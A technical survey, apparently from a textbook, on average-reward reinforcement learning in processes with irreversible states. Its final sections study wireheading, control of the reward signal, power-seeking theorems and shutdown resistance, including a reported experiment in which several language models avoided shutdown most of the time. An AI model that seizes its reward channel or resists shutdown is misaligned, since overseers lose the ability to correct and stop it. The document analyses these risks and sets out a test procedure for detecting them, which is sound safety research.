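Wan and colleagues proved that RVI Q-learning converges in weakly communicating processes, but under stricter conditions than discounted Q-learning needs. Its updates are not guaranteed to shrink the largest error by a factor of γ, as discounted updates are, so the proof requires the agent to update each state-action pair on a positive fraction of steps and to spread the updates fairly evenly.

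The method doesn't work for a process whose best gain depends on the starting state. When H gives a reward of 0.5, the estimates for staying in W and for H can't both converge, because the first requires f(Q) to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0.5.

### Why sample needs grow with the spread of the bias

Most theory on how much data a learner needs assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner then cannot get stuck after an irreversible move, so the only question is how many samples it needs. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, answer this question for the *plug-in* method, which draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, builds a model from the observed frequencies and solves that model as if it were true.

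With S states, A actions and known rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples needed to get within ε of the best gain with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

S × A × (bias span) × log(SA/δ) / ε².

The *bias span* is the difference between the highest and lowest optimal bias across all states. The result covers weakly communicating processes. Zurek and Chen also prove that no learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance can do better by more than a constant factor when the span is at least 1.

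A process with two states shows where the span comes from. One state pays 0, the other pays 1, and at each step the process switches with a small probability q. The gain is ½ and the bias span is 1/(2q), because starting in the better state brings an advantage that lasts until the process switches. With n samples per state, the learner sees only about nq switches from each, so its estimates of the switching probabilities have a typical relative error of 1/√(nq). Carrying that error through to the gain shows that a typical error of ε requires

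n = (bias span)/(4ε²).

If q is 1%, the span is 50, and reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 125,000 samples per state. If q is 0.01%, the same accuracy takes 12.5 million.

The variance per step averages at most about twice the span, rather than growing with its square. A chance move between states with very different biases adds noise in proportion to the difference, but these large jumps must be rare because, with rewards between 0 and 1, a difference of 50 takes at least 50 steps to build up.

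The optimal method in this result requires a known bound on the span. A second result covers a version that doesn't require one and computes a bias-optimal policy for the estimated model. The number of samples it requires grows with the *diameter*, which is the expected time the quickest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter is never smaller than the span and can be much larger.

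Earlier bounds had extra logarithmic factors that grew with the accuracy required. Proving these bounds was difficult because the estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated probabilities, so the usual error bars don't apply. Earlier proofs removed this dependence by turning one state at a time into an absorbing state with a fixed value and checking a fine grid of possible values. Zurek and Chen show that a certain error measure always increases with this value, so checking two endpoints is enough.

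These formulas describe how the number of samples needed scales, but they are no use for planning how many to collect. With 100 pairs, a span of 50 and 95% confidence, the theorem's constants give a requirement of about 3 trillion samples per pair to get within 0.01. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize these constants.

### Exits too rare to see

In general processes, the bias span is not enough. For example, a robot might choose at each step between resting for a reward of 0.5 and working for a reward of 1. Each step of work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping it into a pit, where the reward is 0 forever. Always resting has a gain of 0.5, and always working has a gain of 0.

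A learner that samples "work" 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing a fall. If it sees none, it estimates the gain of working as 1, an error as large as the whole range of rewards. It needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

The mistake hardly affects a discounted learner. At γ = 0.99, always working is worth 99.0, or 100 under the faulty model, while resting is worth 50. The learner therefore finds the best policy for its discounted objective from little data, but even with perfect knowledge it would work until it fell.

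Rare exits can make learning expensive even when the bias span is zero. Suppose a waiting room pays 0.5 per step, and the agent leaves it with probability p at each step. It then lands with equal probability in a permanent state that pays 1 or one that pays 0. The gain from the waiting room is 0.5, which is also its reward, so the bias is 0 everywhere. To estimate the gain, the learner has to observe where the agent lands, and each observed exit takes 1/p samples on average. A typical error of ε requires

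n = (expected wait)/(4ε²),

which has the same form as before, with the time before settling in place of the span. With p at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 0.01, that is 25 million samples. Zurek and Chen had already shown in 2024 that general processes need samples in proportion to the sum of the two quantities, where the second bounds the expected time that any policy spends in transient states.

### Dividing the environment into regions

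Yu and Heidt give their learner one piece of knowledge in advance, the *transition graph*. It lists the possible next states for each action, without their probabilities, like the drawing in the first section. From the graph, the learner computes *Bather's decomposition*:

1. Find every closed region in which all states can reach one another. These regions form level 0.
2. Set aside the transient states from which every policy is certain to reach level 0.
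3. Among the states that remain, drop every action that could lead out of the remaining set. Then repeat the procedure to get level 1, and continue until no states are left.

In the crossing problem, H is level 0, the passage states are transient, and W is level 1, with "stay" as its only action. In the rooms-and-pit problem, the pit is level 0 and the three rooms together form level 1. Under any policy, the agent's long-run behaviour takes place inside the regions that have a level.

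RVI Q-learning then runs separately in each region, using only actions that keep the agent in that region. Each region has a single best gain because it is communicating. The best gain is 1 for W and 2 for H.

The learner next solves a stop-or-leave problem in which each region is a single state. In each region, the agent can stop for a one-off reward equal to the region's estimated gain, or take one of the exits for a reward of 0. Transient states also give a reward of 0, so the total reward is the gain of the region where the agent stops. In W, stopping is worth 1 and leaving is worth 2, so the agent leaves. If the reward in H is 0.5, leaving is worth 0.5 and the agent stops. In the risky crossing of the last section, leaving is worth 1.2. Every policy eventually stops, so Q-learning can solve this problem without a discount.

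The last part turns these decisions into a policy. Where stopping is best, the agent follows what it learned inside the region. Elsewhere, it takes the quickest route to the chosen exit.

All the learning happens at the same time. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the gain estimates converge and the policy is gain-optimal from every state after some finite time, but the algorithm does not indicate when that time has been reached. The proof also requires the learner to keep updating every relevant pair, including those in regions an agent could never re-enter.

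The graph helps a learner that has never seen a fall. Because work can lead to the pit, it counts as an exit from the room however rare the fall is, so the room's own gain is the 0.5 from resting. In the stop-or-leave problem, working is worth 0.9999 × 0.5 = 0.49995. Once its estimates settle, the learner values work at 0.5, so it overrates work by 0.00005 instead of by 1.

This works only if the graph is complete. If it omits the arrow from work to the pit, the learner again mistakes the room for a safe place with a gain of 1. Yu and Heidt consider the assumption natural for simulators, whose code often shows which outcomes are possible, but call it a genuine restriction. They suggest that a learner could discover the graph through persistent exploration, which would again require trying the irreversible actions.

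### Two refinements and their thresholds

The base algorithm ignores rewards on the way to a region, so it can lose a lot of reward before it gets there. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent should leave a three-state region through its first state, after which it earns 1 per step forever. From the second state, the quickest route to the exit gives a reward of −K, while a detour through the third state takes one more step and gives a reward of 2. The base algorithm takes the quickest route, however large K is. In another example, staying and leaving both have a gain of 0, but leaving gives a one-off reward of 1 or −1. The stop-or-leave problem is the same in both cases, so the learner can't use it to decide whether to leave.

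The first refinement approximately solves the full gain and bias equations. It sorts regions into those where staying is better, those where leaving is better, and near-ties. It keeps the learned values for regions where staying is better, and runs undiscounted Q-learning on all other states with the estimated gain subtracted from each reward. A small penalty in the near-tied regions makes the agent leave them, which keeps the estimates from drifting.

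The second refinement seeks the policy with the best bias. It also subtracts the estimated gain, then runs discounted Q-learning with γ close to 1 on the actions that roughly preserve the gain. The resulting values approximate the optimal bias. In theory the learner could stop there, but with γ near 1, policies with slightly worse bias look almost as good, and sampling noise hides the difference. The learner therefore searches the near-best policies for the one with the lowest long-run average of these values, because a policy's bias is roughly the value of the starting state minus this average.

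The penalty in the first refinement matters when leaving is permanent. If H yields a reward of 1 per step, the same as W, an agent using this refinement crosses a 10-step passage and gives up 10 units of reward with no later gain. Yu and Heidt describe a variant that keeps the agent in near-tied regions, and the second refinement also keeps it in W.

Both refinements can fail on the robot that rests or works. They treat an action as preserving the gain if the loss is below a threshold. The experiments used two thresholds, 0.03 and 0.06, so that borderline actions wouldn't keep switching between passing and failing this test. One step of work lowers the expected gain by only 0.00005, which is below both thresholds, so work passes. After subtracting the gain of 0.5, the reward per step is 0.5 for work and 0 for rest, so the robot works until it falls.

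This doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee a gain-optimal policy only if the thresholds are small enough. For the first refinement, the loss is at most the upper threshold times the expected number of risky steps. Here that bound is 0.06 × 10,000 = 600, in a problem where no reward exceeds 1. To exclude work, the thresholds would have to be below 0.00005, and a designer who doesn't know the risk can't tell how low to set them.

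### How the algorithms did in tests

Yu and Heidt tested the algorithms on 100 randomly generated processes with 20 to 147 states. In 77 of them, the best gain depended on the starting state. After 750,000 rounds of updates, the base algorithm's policy was within 0.01 of the best gain from about 96% of states on average. That percentage was similar for the second refinement and slightly lower for the first.

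The algorithms ranked differently on rewards collected before settling. Both refinements stayed near an exact benchmark in almost every process, while the base algorithm sometimes did very badly. In the worst case it averaged about −1,380 before settling, because its quickest routes passed through states with rewards between −8 and −5. The benchmark policy took routes through the same regions with rewards as high as 10.

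The refinements occasionally missed the best gain by a wide margin. Yu and Heidt suspect approximation error but have not confirmed it, and they describe the experiments as preliminary. Each round also updated every state-action pair, so no learner faced the consequences of an irreversible move. The tests show that the algorithms can find the right commitments from complete data, which is much easier than learning them in a single lifetime.

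### Adjusting action probabilities directly

In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, the learner instead changes the probability of each action gradually, and it doesn't need the transition graph in advance. All policies that give every action a positive probability have the same transient states and closed regions, so the learner can find them by running any such policy until it settles and noting which states keep recurring.

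The time this takes depends on the *transient half-life*, the number of steps after which a policy has at least a 50% chance of having settled, whichever state it starts in. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving W at each step, the half-life is about 693,000 steps, and it takes about 3.7 million steps to reach a 97.5% chance of having left.

Inside closed regions, the method favours actions with a high relative value, much as RVI Q-learning does. In transient states, it favours actions with a high expected gain afterwards. In the crossing problem, every policy the method searches over ends up in H, so "stay" and "cross" have the same expected gain afterwards. The probability of crossing therefore stays at its initial value, whether the reward in H is 2 or 0.5.

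The method does better when the agent has to choose between two permanent states. If one state gives a reward of 2 per step and the other gives 0.5, the method shifts towards the first. When every probability must be at least 1%, the gain reaches 1.985.

The proven bound on the number of samples it needs is far higher than the plug-in method's. For a fixed floor, the bound grows as 1/ε¹² for constant step sizes and 1/ε⁶ for suitably increasing ones, so cutting the error tenfold multiplies it by a trillion or a million, respectively. For the plug-in method, the factor is 100. These are upper bounds, and the method may need fewer samples in practice.

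### Discounting as a tool for learning

A designer who cares only about the long run may still have good reasons to discount during learning. Discounted Q-learning converges under weaker conditions than RVI Q-learning, and works in multichain processes without any decomposition. Discounting also appears inside methods for average reward. To get the bound based on the bias span, Zurek and Chen solve a discounted problem whose effective horizon is

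√(n × span / log(8SA/δ)),

where n is the number of samples per pair. With 100 pairs, a span of 50, 95% confidence and 125,000 samples, the horizon is about 800 steps. A hundred times as much data makes it ten times as long. With little data, a longer horizon would mostly amplify errors in the model.

The plug-in method needs a number of samples proportional to the cube of the effective horizon to get within a fixed distance of the best discounted return. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon 10 times as long, so the method needs 1,000 times as many samples. If the designer instead fixes the error per step, which lets the error in the total return grow with the horizon, it needs 10 times as many.

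A deeper objection concerns *function approximation*, where an agent uses a formula or neural network instead of a separate entry for every state. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik and four colleagues argued that discounting is incompatible with function approximation for control in tasks that never end. With a full table, one policy is best from every state at once, but if an agent can't represent every policy, there may be no best policy for all states among those it can represent.

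Suppose an agent alternates between two states, X and Y, that look the same to it, so it must always take the same action. Action a pays 2 in X and 0 in Y, and action b pays 0 in X and 1.9 in Y. At γ = 0.9 the returns are:

| Policy | Return from X | Return from Y | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 10.53 | 9.47 | 1 |
| Always b | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0.95 |

Action a is better from X and b is better from Y, so the discounted criterion doesn't determine which the agent should prefer. One remedy is to average each policy's returns over the states it visits in the long run, which gives 10 for a and 9.5 for b. By White's result on constant discounts, this average ranks policies by their gain for any γ, and Naik and colleagues concluded that one should maximize average reward explicitly.

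One obvious solution is to fix a distribution of starting states and maximize the expected discounted return from it. This problem is well defined, but its answer still depends on γ. If the agent always starts in Y, b is better at γ = 0.9. The drawback is that the choice depends on the starting state even when the agent runs for so long that the start hardly affects its rewards. In this example, raising γ above 0.95 also removes that dependence, because a is then better from both states.

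The objection is much weaker where mistakes are irreversible, because the average-reward ranking of policies can then depend on the starting state too. Suppose an agent starts in one of two sealed rooms that look the same, and action a gives reward only in the first room while action b gives reward only in the second. Always choosing a has the higher gain from the first room, always choosing b has the higher gain from the second, and no choice of γ removes this conflict. The policy-gradient paper therefore averages the gain over a distribution of starting states. In multichain processes, a designer whose agent can't represent every policy needs such a distribution under either criterion.

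### Centering the rewards

Discounting also has a more practical drawback, which is easy to fix. When γ is close to 1, a discounted value consists mostly of the gain divided by 1 − γ. For the robot in the three rooms at γ = 0.999, every good value is near 1,000, and the differences that determine its choices are about 1. A learner whose estimates start at 0 has to raise them all by about 1,000 and still get the small differences right.

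*Reward centering* subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before the usual discounted update. This does not change the best policy in an endless task with a single γ. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan, Tomar and Sutton reported that it substantially improved discounted learning at commonly used values of γ, and more so as γ approached 1. Adding a constant to every reward made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect the centered ones. When the agent learns about one policy while following another, a plain running average estimates the average reward of the policy it follows, so they update the estimate with the learning error instead, as differential Q-learning does.

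Subtracting a single average can't center the values of two regions with different gains. If an agent has spent a long time in W, its estimate of the average is about 1, and at γ = 0.999 the centered value of H is still 1,000. The second refinement of Yu and Heidt avoids this by subtracting a separate gain for each state, which keeps all the values bounded as γ approaches 1. But this also removes the difference in gain between regions, so a permanent state with a low gain no longer looks bad. The agent is kept out of such a state only by the earlier check on which actions preserve the gain, and the robot that works until it falls has passed that check.

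## Testing whether an agent will lock itself into an unwanted high-reward state

Suppose H, the permanent state in the crossing problem, represents the agent having control of its own reward signal. Once in H, the agent gives itself a reward of 2 per step forever and does no useful work.

Locking into an unwanted high-reward state is usually called *wireheading*, though researchers define the term differently. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) uses it for any pursuit of reward that departs from the system's long-term objectives. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reserves it for tampering with the reward channel. An agent that instead exploits a rewarding cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, is *farming*. A better reward function can stop an agent from farming, but it won't help once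 the agent controls the reward signal.

### What each criterion will pay

Suppose H is one step away and the designers charge a one-off fee for entering it. The entering step has no other reward, H then pays R per step, and staying in W pays 1. By the break-even rule for geometric discounting, the agent enters if the fee is below

(γR − 1)/(1 − γ).

| Criterion | Largest fee if H pays 2 | If H pays 100 |
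|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 8 | 890 |
| γ = 0.99 | 98 | 9,800 |
| γ = 0.999 | 998 | 98,900 |
| Average reward or Blackwell optimality | Any finite fee | Any finite fee |

A more patient agent will give up more reward to lock itself into the unwanted high-reward state H, and an agent that doesn't discount will give up any finite amount. Assigning H a lower discount factor helps only while H's reward stays modest.

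Fees are a weaker barrier than distance if the agent can set its own reward. At γ = 0.99, raising R from 2 to 100 makes the longest passage the agent will accept about seven times as long, but the largest fee it will accept 100 times as high. The highest reward the signal can carry therefore matters as much as the discount factor.

### Addiction in the game of Snake

In 2018, Behzadan and colleagues studied wireheading as a form of addiction. They started from Redish's 2004 model, in which a learner changes its estimates only when a reward differs from its prediction. An ordinary reward stops changing these estimates once the learner predicts it correctly, but a drug such as cocaine triggers the "better than predicted" signal every time, so the learner values drug-taking more and more.

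Their test used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid and grows by one cell for each seed it eats. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or its own tail. They added a drug that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells. The snake never shrinks, so each dose makes the rest of the game harder.

They call a choice addictive if the drug leads to a worse future but the agent still values it more. Count reward in seeds, and let V be the value of the future after eating a seed and V/l, with l above 1, the value after taking the drug. The agent takes the drug if

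k + γV/l > 1 + γV, which means (k − 1)/γ > V(1 − 1/l).

The snake starts with 4 cells on an 8 × 8 grid, which leaves room for at most 60 seeds, so V can't exceed 60. The agent is therefore certain to choose the drug if (k − 1)/γ > 60. If k < u as well, the drug gives less reward per cell of growth than seeds do, so taking it lowers the total reward the snake can reach.

A lower γ makes the main condition easier to meet. In this game, impatience encourages the bad choice, just as it makes an agent enter a poor permanent state for a one-off bonus.

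Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents at γ = 0.9 with a drug that had no effect, one with k = 1.5 and u = 4, and one with k = 6 and u = 8. They repeated the training 20 times for each setting and then ran 100 tests. The agents whose drug had no effect scored clearly higher, although the others could earn extra reward from the drug. In the other two settings, the agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

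The setting with k = 6 does not satisfy both conditions, although the paper says it does, because (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6, far below 60. At γ = 0.9, k would have to be above 55, and so would u, which means a single dose would nearly fill the board. The limit of 60 also ignores discounting. At γ = 0.9, a seed on every step would be worth only 10 seeds, which lowers the requirement to k > 10, but k = 6 is still too small. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so addiction can occur without them, but the experiment didn't test them. It also didn't reproduce Redish's mechanism, because a Q-learning agent can learn to predict the drug's reward like any other reward.

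Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents were stuck in a local optimum and that better exploration could free them. If so, the learning algorithm failed to find the best policy. But a discount factor of 0.9 could also have made drug-taking the best policy, and they didn't compute the best policy to check.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer made that comparison in an experiment published in November 2026. The main task was DoorKey-8x8, in which an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving the task at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, and failing gives a reward of 0.

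The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore, picking up an object lowers the need to grasp, and opening, closing or unlocking a door lowers the need to open. The agent's *drive* D is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its extra reward at each step is the fall in D.

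This extra reward has a fixed limit. Over T steps the terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Since D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and D can't be negative, no policy can collect more than 0.75 reward per episode. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds for any discount factor γ. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as safer targets, because an agent gains little by pushing them to extremes.

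Metoyer then gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start earns the whole 0.75 at once, and the agent can still solve the task. In a layout with a 17-step solution, pressing once and then solving is worth about 1.57 at γ = 0.99, minus a small amount for needs that grow back. In each of the 200 layouts Metoyer sampled, the best plan that pressed the button and solved the task was worth at least 1.46. An agent that doesn't solve the task gets at most 0.75, so solving is optimal with or without the button.

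The trained agents nearly always failed. Metoyer used the standard algorithm PPO at γ = 0.99, with two speeds of need growth. In half of the runs, PPO also normalized its *advantages*, rescaling its estimates of how much better than expected each action turned out.

| Need growth per step | Advantage normalization | Runs solved with the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
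| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All settings | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

On a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, agents with the button solved 0 of 20 runs, and agents without it solved all 20.

The agents' policies stayed close to random, and they had not become obsessed with the button. They pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, while an agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions would press it on 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When Metoyer replayed the final policies, they earned 93% to 96% of the maximum from their needs, but their total return was less than half of what a solution would have earned, so the agents were doing badly by their own criterion.

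Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that a nearly random agent already presses the button often enough to collect almost all of the 0.75, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. Nearly every agent reached the goal by chance early on, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it.

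A large enough penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. With growth at 1/160 and normalization on, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20. At 0.1 per press, all 20 runs succeeded, although Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would. On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty that worked was roughly nine times the break-even value. Metoyer did not test any penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. Learning with a penalty of 0.1 was also slower than learning without a button.

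Solving is optimal with or without discounting, so the discount factor did not cause the agents' mistake. A related experiment without the button shows that γ may have little effect on what an agent learns. When needs grew at 1/40 per step, 7 of 10 agents learned to farm, mostly by picking up and dropping the key. Metoyer used a formula for how tempting farming should be to predict that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers, but there were still 7. Farming was not optimal either, since agents that had learned to farm at a faster growth rate had an average discounted return of −0.94 when Metoyer evaluated them.

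No calculation with the criterion would predict this kind of lock-in. Nothing in the task is permanent, and an agent could stop pressing at any step, but it was still pressing after two million steps of training. The evidence covers two small tasks and one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that rewards random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for policies this close to random. The computed solutions also assume that the agent sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 view.

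### Permanent states that most reward functions avoid

Metoyer knew the reward function exactly, but an evaluator who doesn't know an agent's goal can still ask which permanent states would suit most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this for average reward in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can settle in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off permanently. Among all the ways to assign 100 different rewards to these states, one per state, the off state gets the highest reward in 1%, so an average-reward agent avoids being switched off in the other 99%.

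The proof takes each arrangement of rewards that makes it best to settle in the off state and swaps that state's reward with another's, which makes it best to settle in the other state. So at least as many arrangements disfavour the off state as favour it. When the agent has at least two other states to settle in, some reward functions have more arrangements that disfavour it.

The general theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the agent spends in each state. It has two conditions:

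1. Swapping some pairs of states must turn every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one.
2. The patterns outside both sets must share no states with the patterns inside them. Patterns that are never uniquely best don't count.

At least as many arrangements then lead average-optimal policies to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. For a single absorbing state, the conditions hold whenever the agent could instead settle in some other state.

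In the crossing problem, the agent can settle only in W or H, so the theorem gives only a tie. H has the higher reward in half of the arrangements, including the reward function we have been using. The theorem describes a tendency across reward functions and doesn't predict what an agent with a particular reward function will do. If H led to many different long-run options, as control over computers or money might, most arrangements would favour entering it.

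Turner and colleagues state several other limits. "Most" gives every arrangement equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry the theorem needs. It also concerns where agents settle, not which states they pass through. A robot may cross the centre of a room without staying there, but an agent that enters an absorbing state never leaves it.

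The original theorem did not cover discount factors close to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended it to Blackwell-optimal policies for almost all reward functions. Average and Blackwell optimality can favour different long-run patterns only if two of them tie for the highest gain, and a reward function drawn from a continuous distribution has no such ties.

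The exceptions may be more common in practice than "almost all" suggests, because designers often use rewards that are 0 almost everywhere, as DoorKey's task reward is. Turner's counterexample gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. More states are reachable by going up than by going down, so most placements of the reward make going up strictly Blackwell optimal. But if the agent only passes through the rewarded state, the reward doesn't affect the gain, and going up and going down tie under average reward.

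*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies a similar swap to goals that an agent has learned. It considers a situation that the agent never met in training, where shutting down is optimal under its learned goal. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down suboptimal if the expected discounted number of visits to that state is above 1. For a state that the agent can visit every tenth step, this requires γ above about 0.93.

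The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, because training never covered those states. Krakovna and Kramar treat all such goals as equally likely, which Thorstad finds implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Training shapes behaviour in new situations because agents learn general features of the situations they trained on.

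Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more broadly that showing power would help with many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it at any cost, because an agent may have several goals at once. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it. The objection is weak against an agent that maximizes a single reward stream, but it is uncertain whether trained agents do this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, and Metoyer's agents plainly didn't.

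### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley's theorem on patience doesn't require a reward function or geometric discounting. It describes each possible future by how much the agent achieves at each step and when, if ever, someone presses its shutdown button. It makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- They don't depend on which other options are available.
- They are complete, so the agent can compare any two options.
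- They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The agent is indifferent between futures with the same achievements at each step and the same time of shutdown.

The agent must also be patient at least sometimes. It must accept some earlier losses for large enough later gains, and refuse some earlier gains because the later losses would be too large.

In a case where the agent is patient, we can compare a future in which it keeps running with one in which someone shuts it down partway through. If the agent prefers to keep running, it also prefers accepting the early loss, running on and collecting the later gain to being shut down. It will therefore accept the early loss to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, it will give up an early gain to cause it. If it is indifferent, it will do either.

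In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. If someone is going to shut it down at step 2, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover the 101. With geometric discounting, the most facts an agent would give up is 50 if γ = 0.5, 90 if γ = 0.9, and 99 if γ = 0.99, so even a very impatient agent will give up something. Thornley asks whether designers can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button requires the agent to give up more than this maximum.

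In a 2026 reply, Thorstad mainly criticizes a companion theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human preferences would care once someone had asked it to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on could do serious harm, but Thornley's model doesn't include requests.

The reply doesn't dispute the patience theorem itself, but part of the reply is relevant here. Under the fourth assumption, an agent can't object to disobedience as such unless its measure of achievement already counts disobedience as a loss. Thornley considers training such an aversion into the agent but doubts that it would be reliable. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or the aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. H is such an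 opportunity if it offers the agent far more reward than anything in training did.

Another option is to drop the requirement that preferences be complete. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. These agents choose at random how long to run, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. But they also choose at random when a longer run would be far more useful. An agent that could triple its running time to collect more coins would often not do so, however many coins were at stake.

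### A test procedure

The following test combines these results to show whether an agent will enter an unwanted permanent state and, if so, what needs fixing.

1. **List the permanent states.** Draw the graph of possible moves and find its closed sets. Include control of the reward signal and of the shutdown mechanism, even if no one expects the agent to reach them. Add any action that rewards the agent without advancing the task, such as Metoyer's button, because a learner can get stuck on one that it could stop using at any time.
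2. **Compute the break-even price of each.** Use the agent's actual criterion. If the agent doesn't discount, check only whether the state has a higher gain than ordinary operation, because no finite price will then keep the agent out.
3. **Vary γ and the cost of entry.** Solve the model again with γ well above and below its current value, and with entry costs on both sides of the break-even price. Then train agents under the same conditions.
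4. **Compare the trained agents with the computed optimum.** Record their returns as well as whether they enter.

| Computed optimum | Trained agent | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Enters H at nearly every γ | Enters | The reward |
| Enters H only in some range of γ | Enters | The criterion |
| Stays out of H | Enters | The learner, or an error in the model |
| Enters H | Stays out | The learner, which may improve |

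In the one-step crossing problem, the reward is at fault. The optimal policy enters H for every γ above 0.5, so no discount factor that is useful for ordinary work will keep the agent out. With a 100-step passage, the outcome depends on the criterion, because the optimal policy enters H only when γ is above 0.9931. A criterion can also discount the future too heavily. If H gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a bonus of 20 on entry, the optimal policy enters at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. With Metoyer's agents, the learner was at fault, and lowering γ would have been the wrong remedy.

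When the optimal policy enters H but the trained agent stays out, the agent may not have learned how to get there. Staying out therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, because more training or a better algorithm could lead it into H.

Most real environments are too large to solve exactly, but Metoyer's method doesn't always require an exact solution. It is enough to find an upper limit on what the agent can earn by locking itself into the unwanted state, and one plan that avoids that state and earns more than the limit. In DoorKey, the limit was 0.75, and an ordinary search found solutions worth about twice as much. If a trained agent still locks itself into the unwanted state, the criterion isn't the cause.

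Counting how often an agent uses a forbidden action can be misleading. Metoyer classed agents as heavy users of the button if they pressed it more than five times per episode, and all 80 agents that had the button qualified. But a random agent would press it about 91 times in a full-length episode. The rate per step is a better measure, particularly when compared with the rates for a random agent and for agents whose button does nothing.

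A language model's response to an unclear instruction can be mistaken for a preference. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned 13 models partway through a set of mathematics problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with clearer instructions before attributing the behavior to the criterion or the learner.

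If none of 20 trained agents enters H, the 95% confidence interval that Metoyer used still includes true rates of up to 17%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of agents would enter H, an evaluator needs about 300 runs with no entries. All runs should take place in a simulator or a sealed copy of the environment, because a real agent that enters H can't be tested again.
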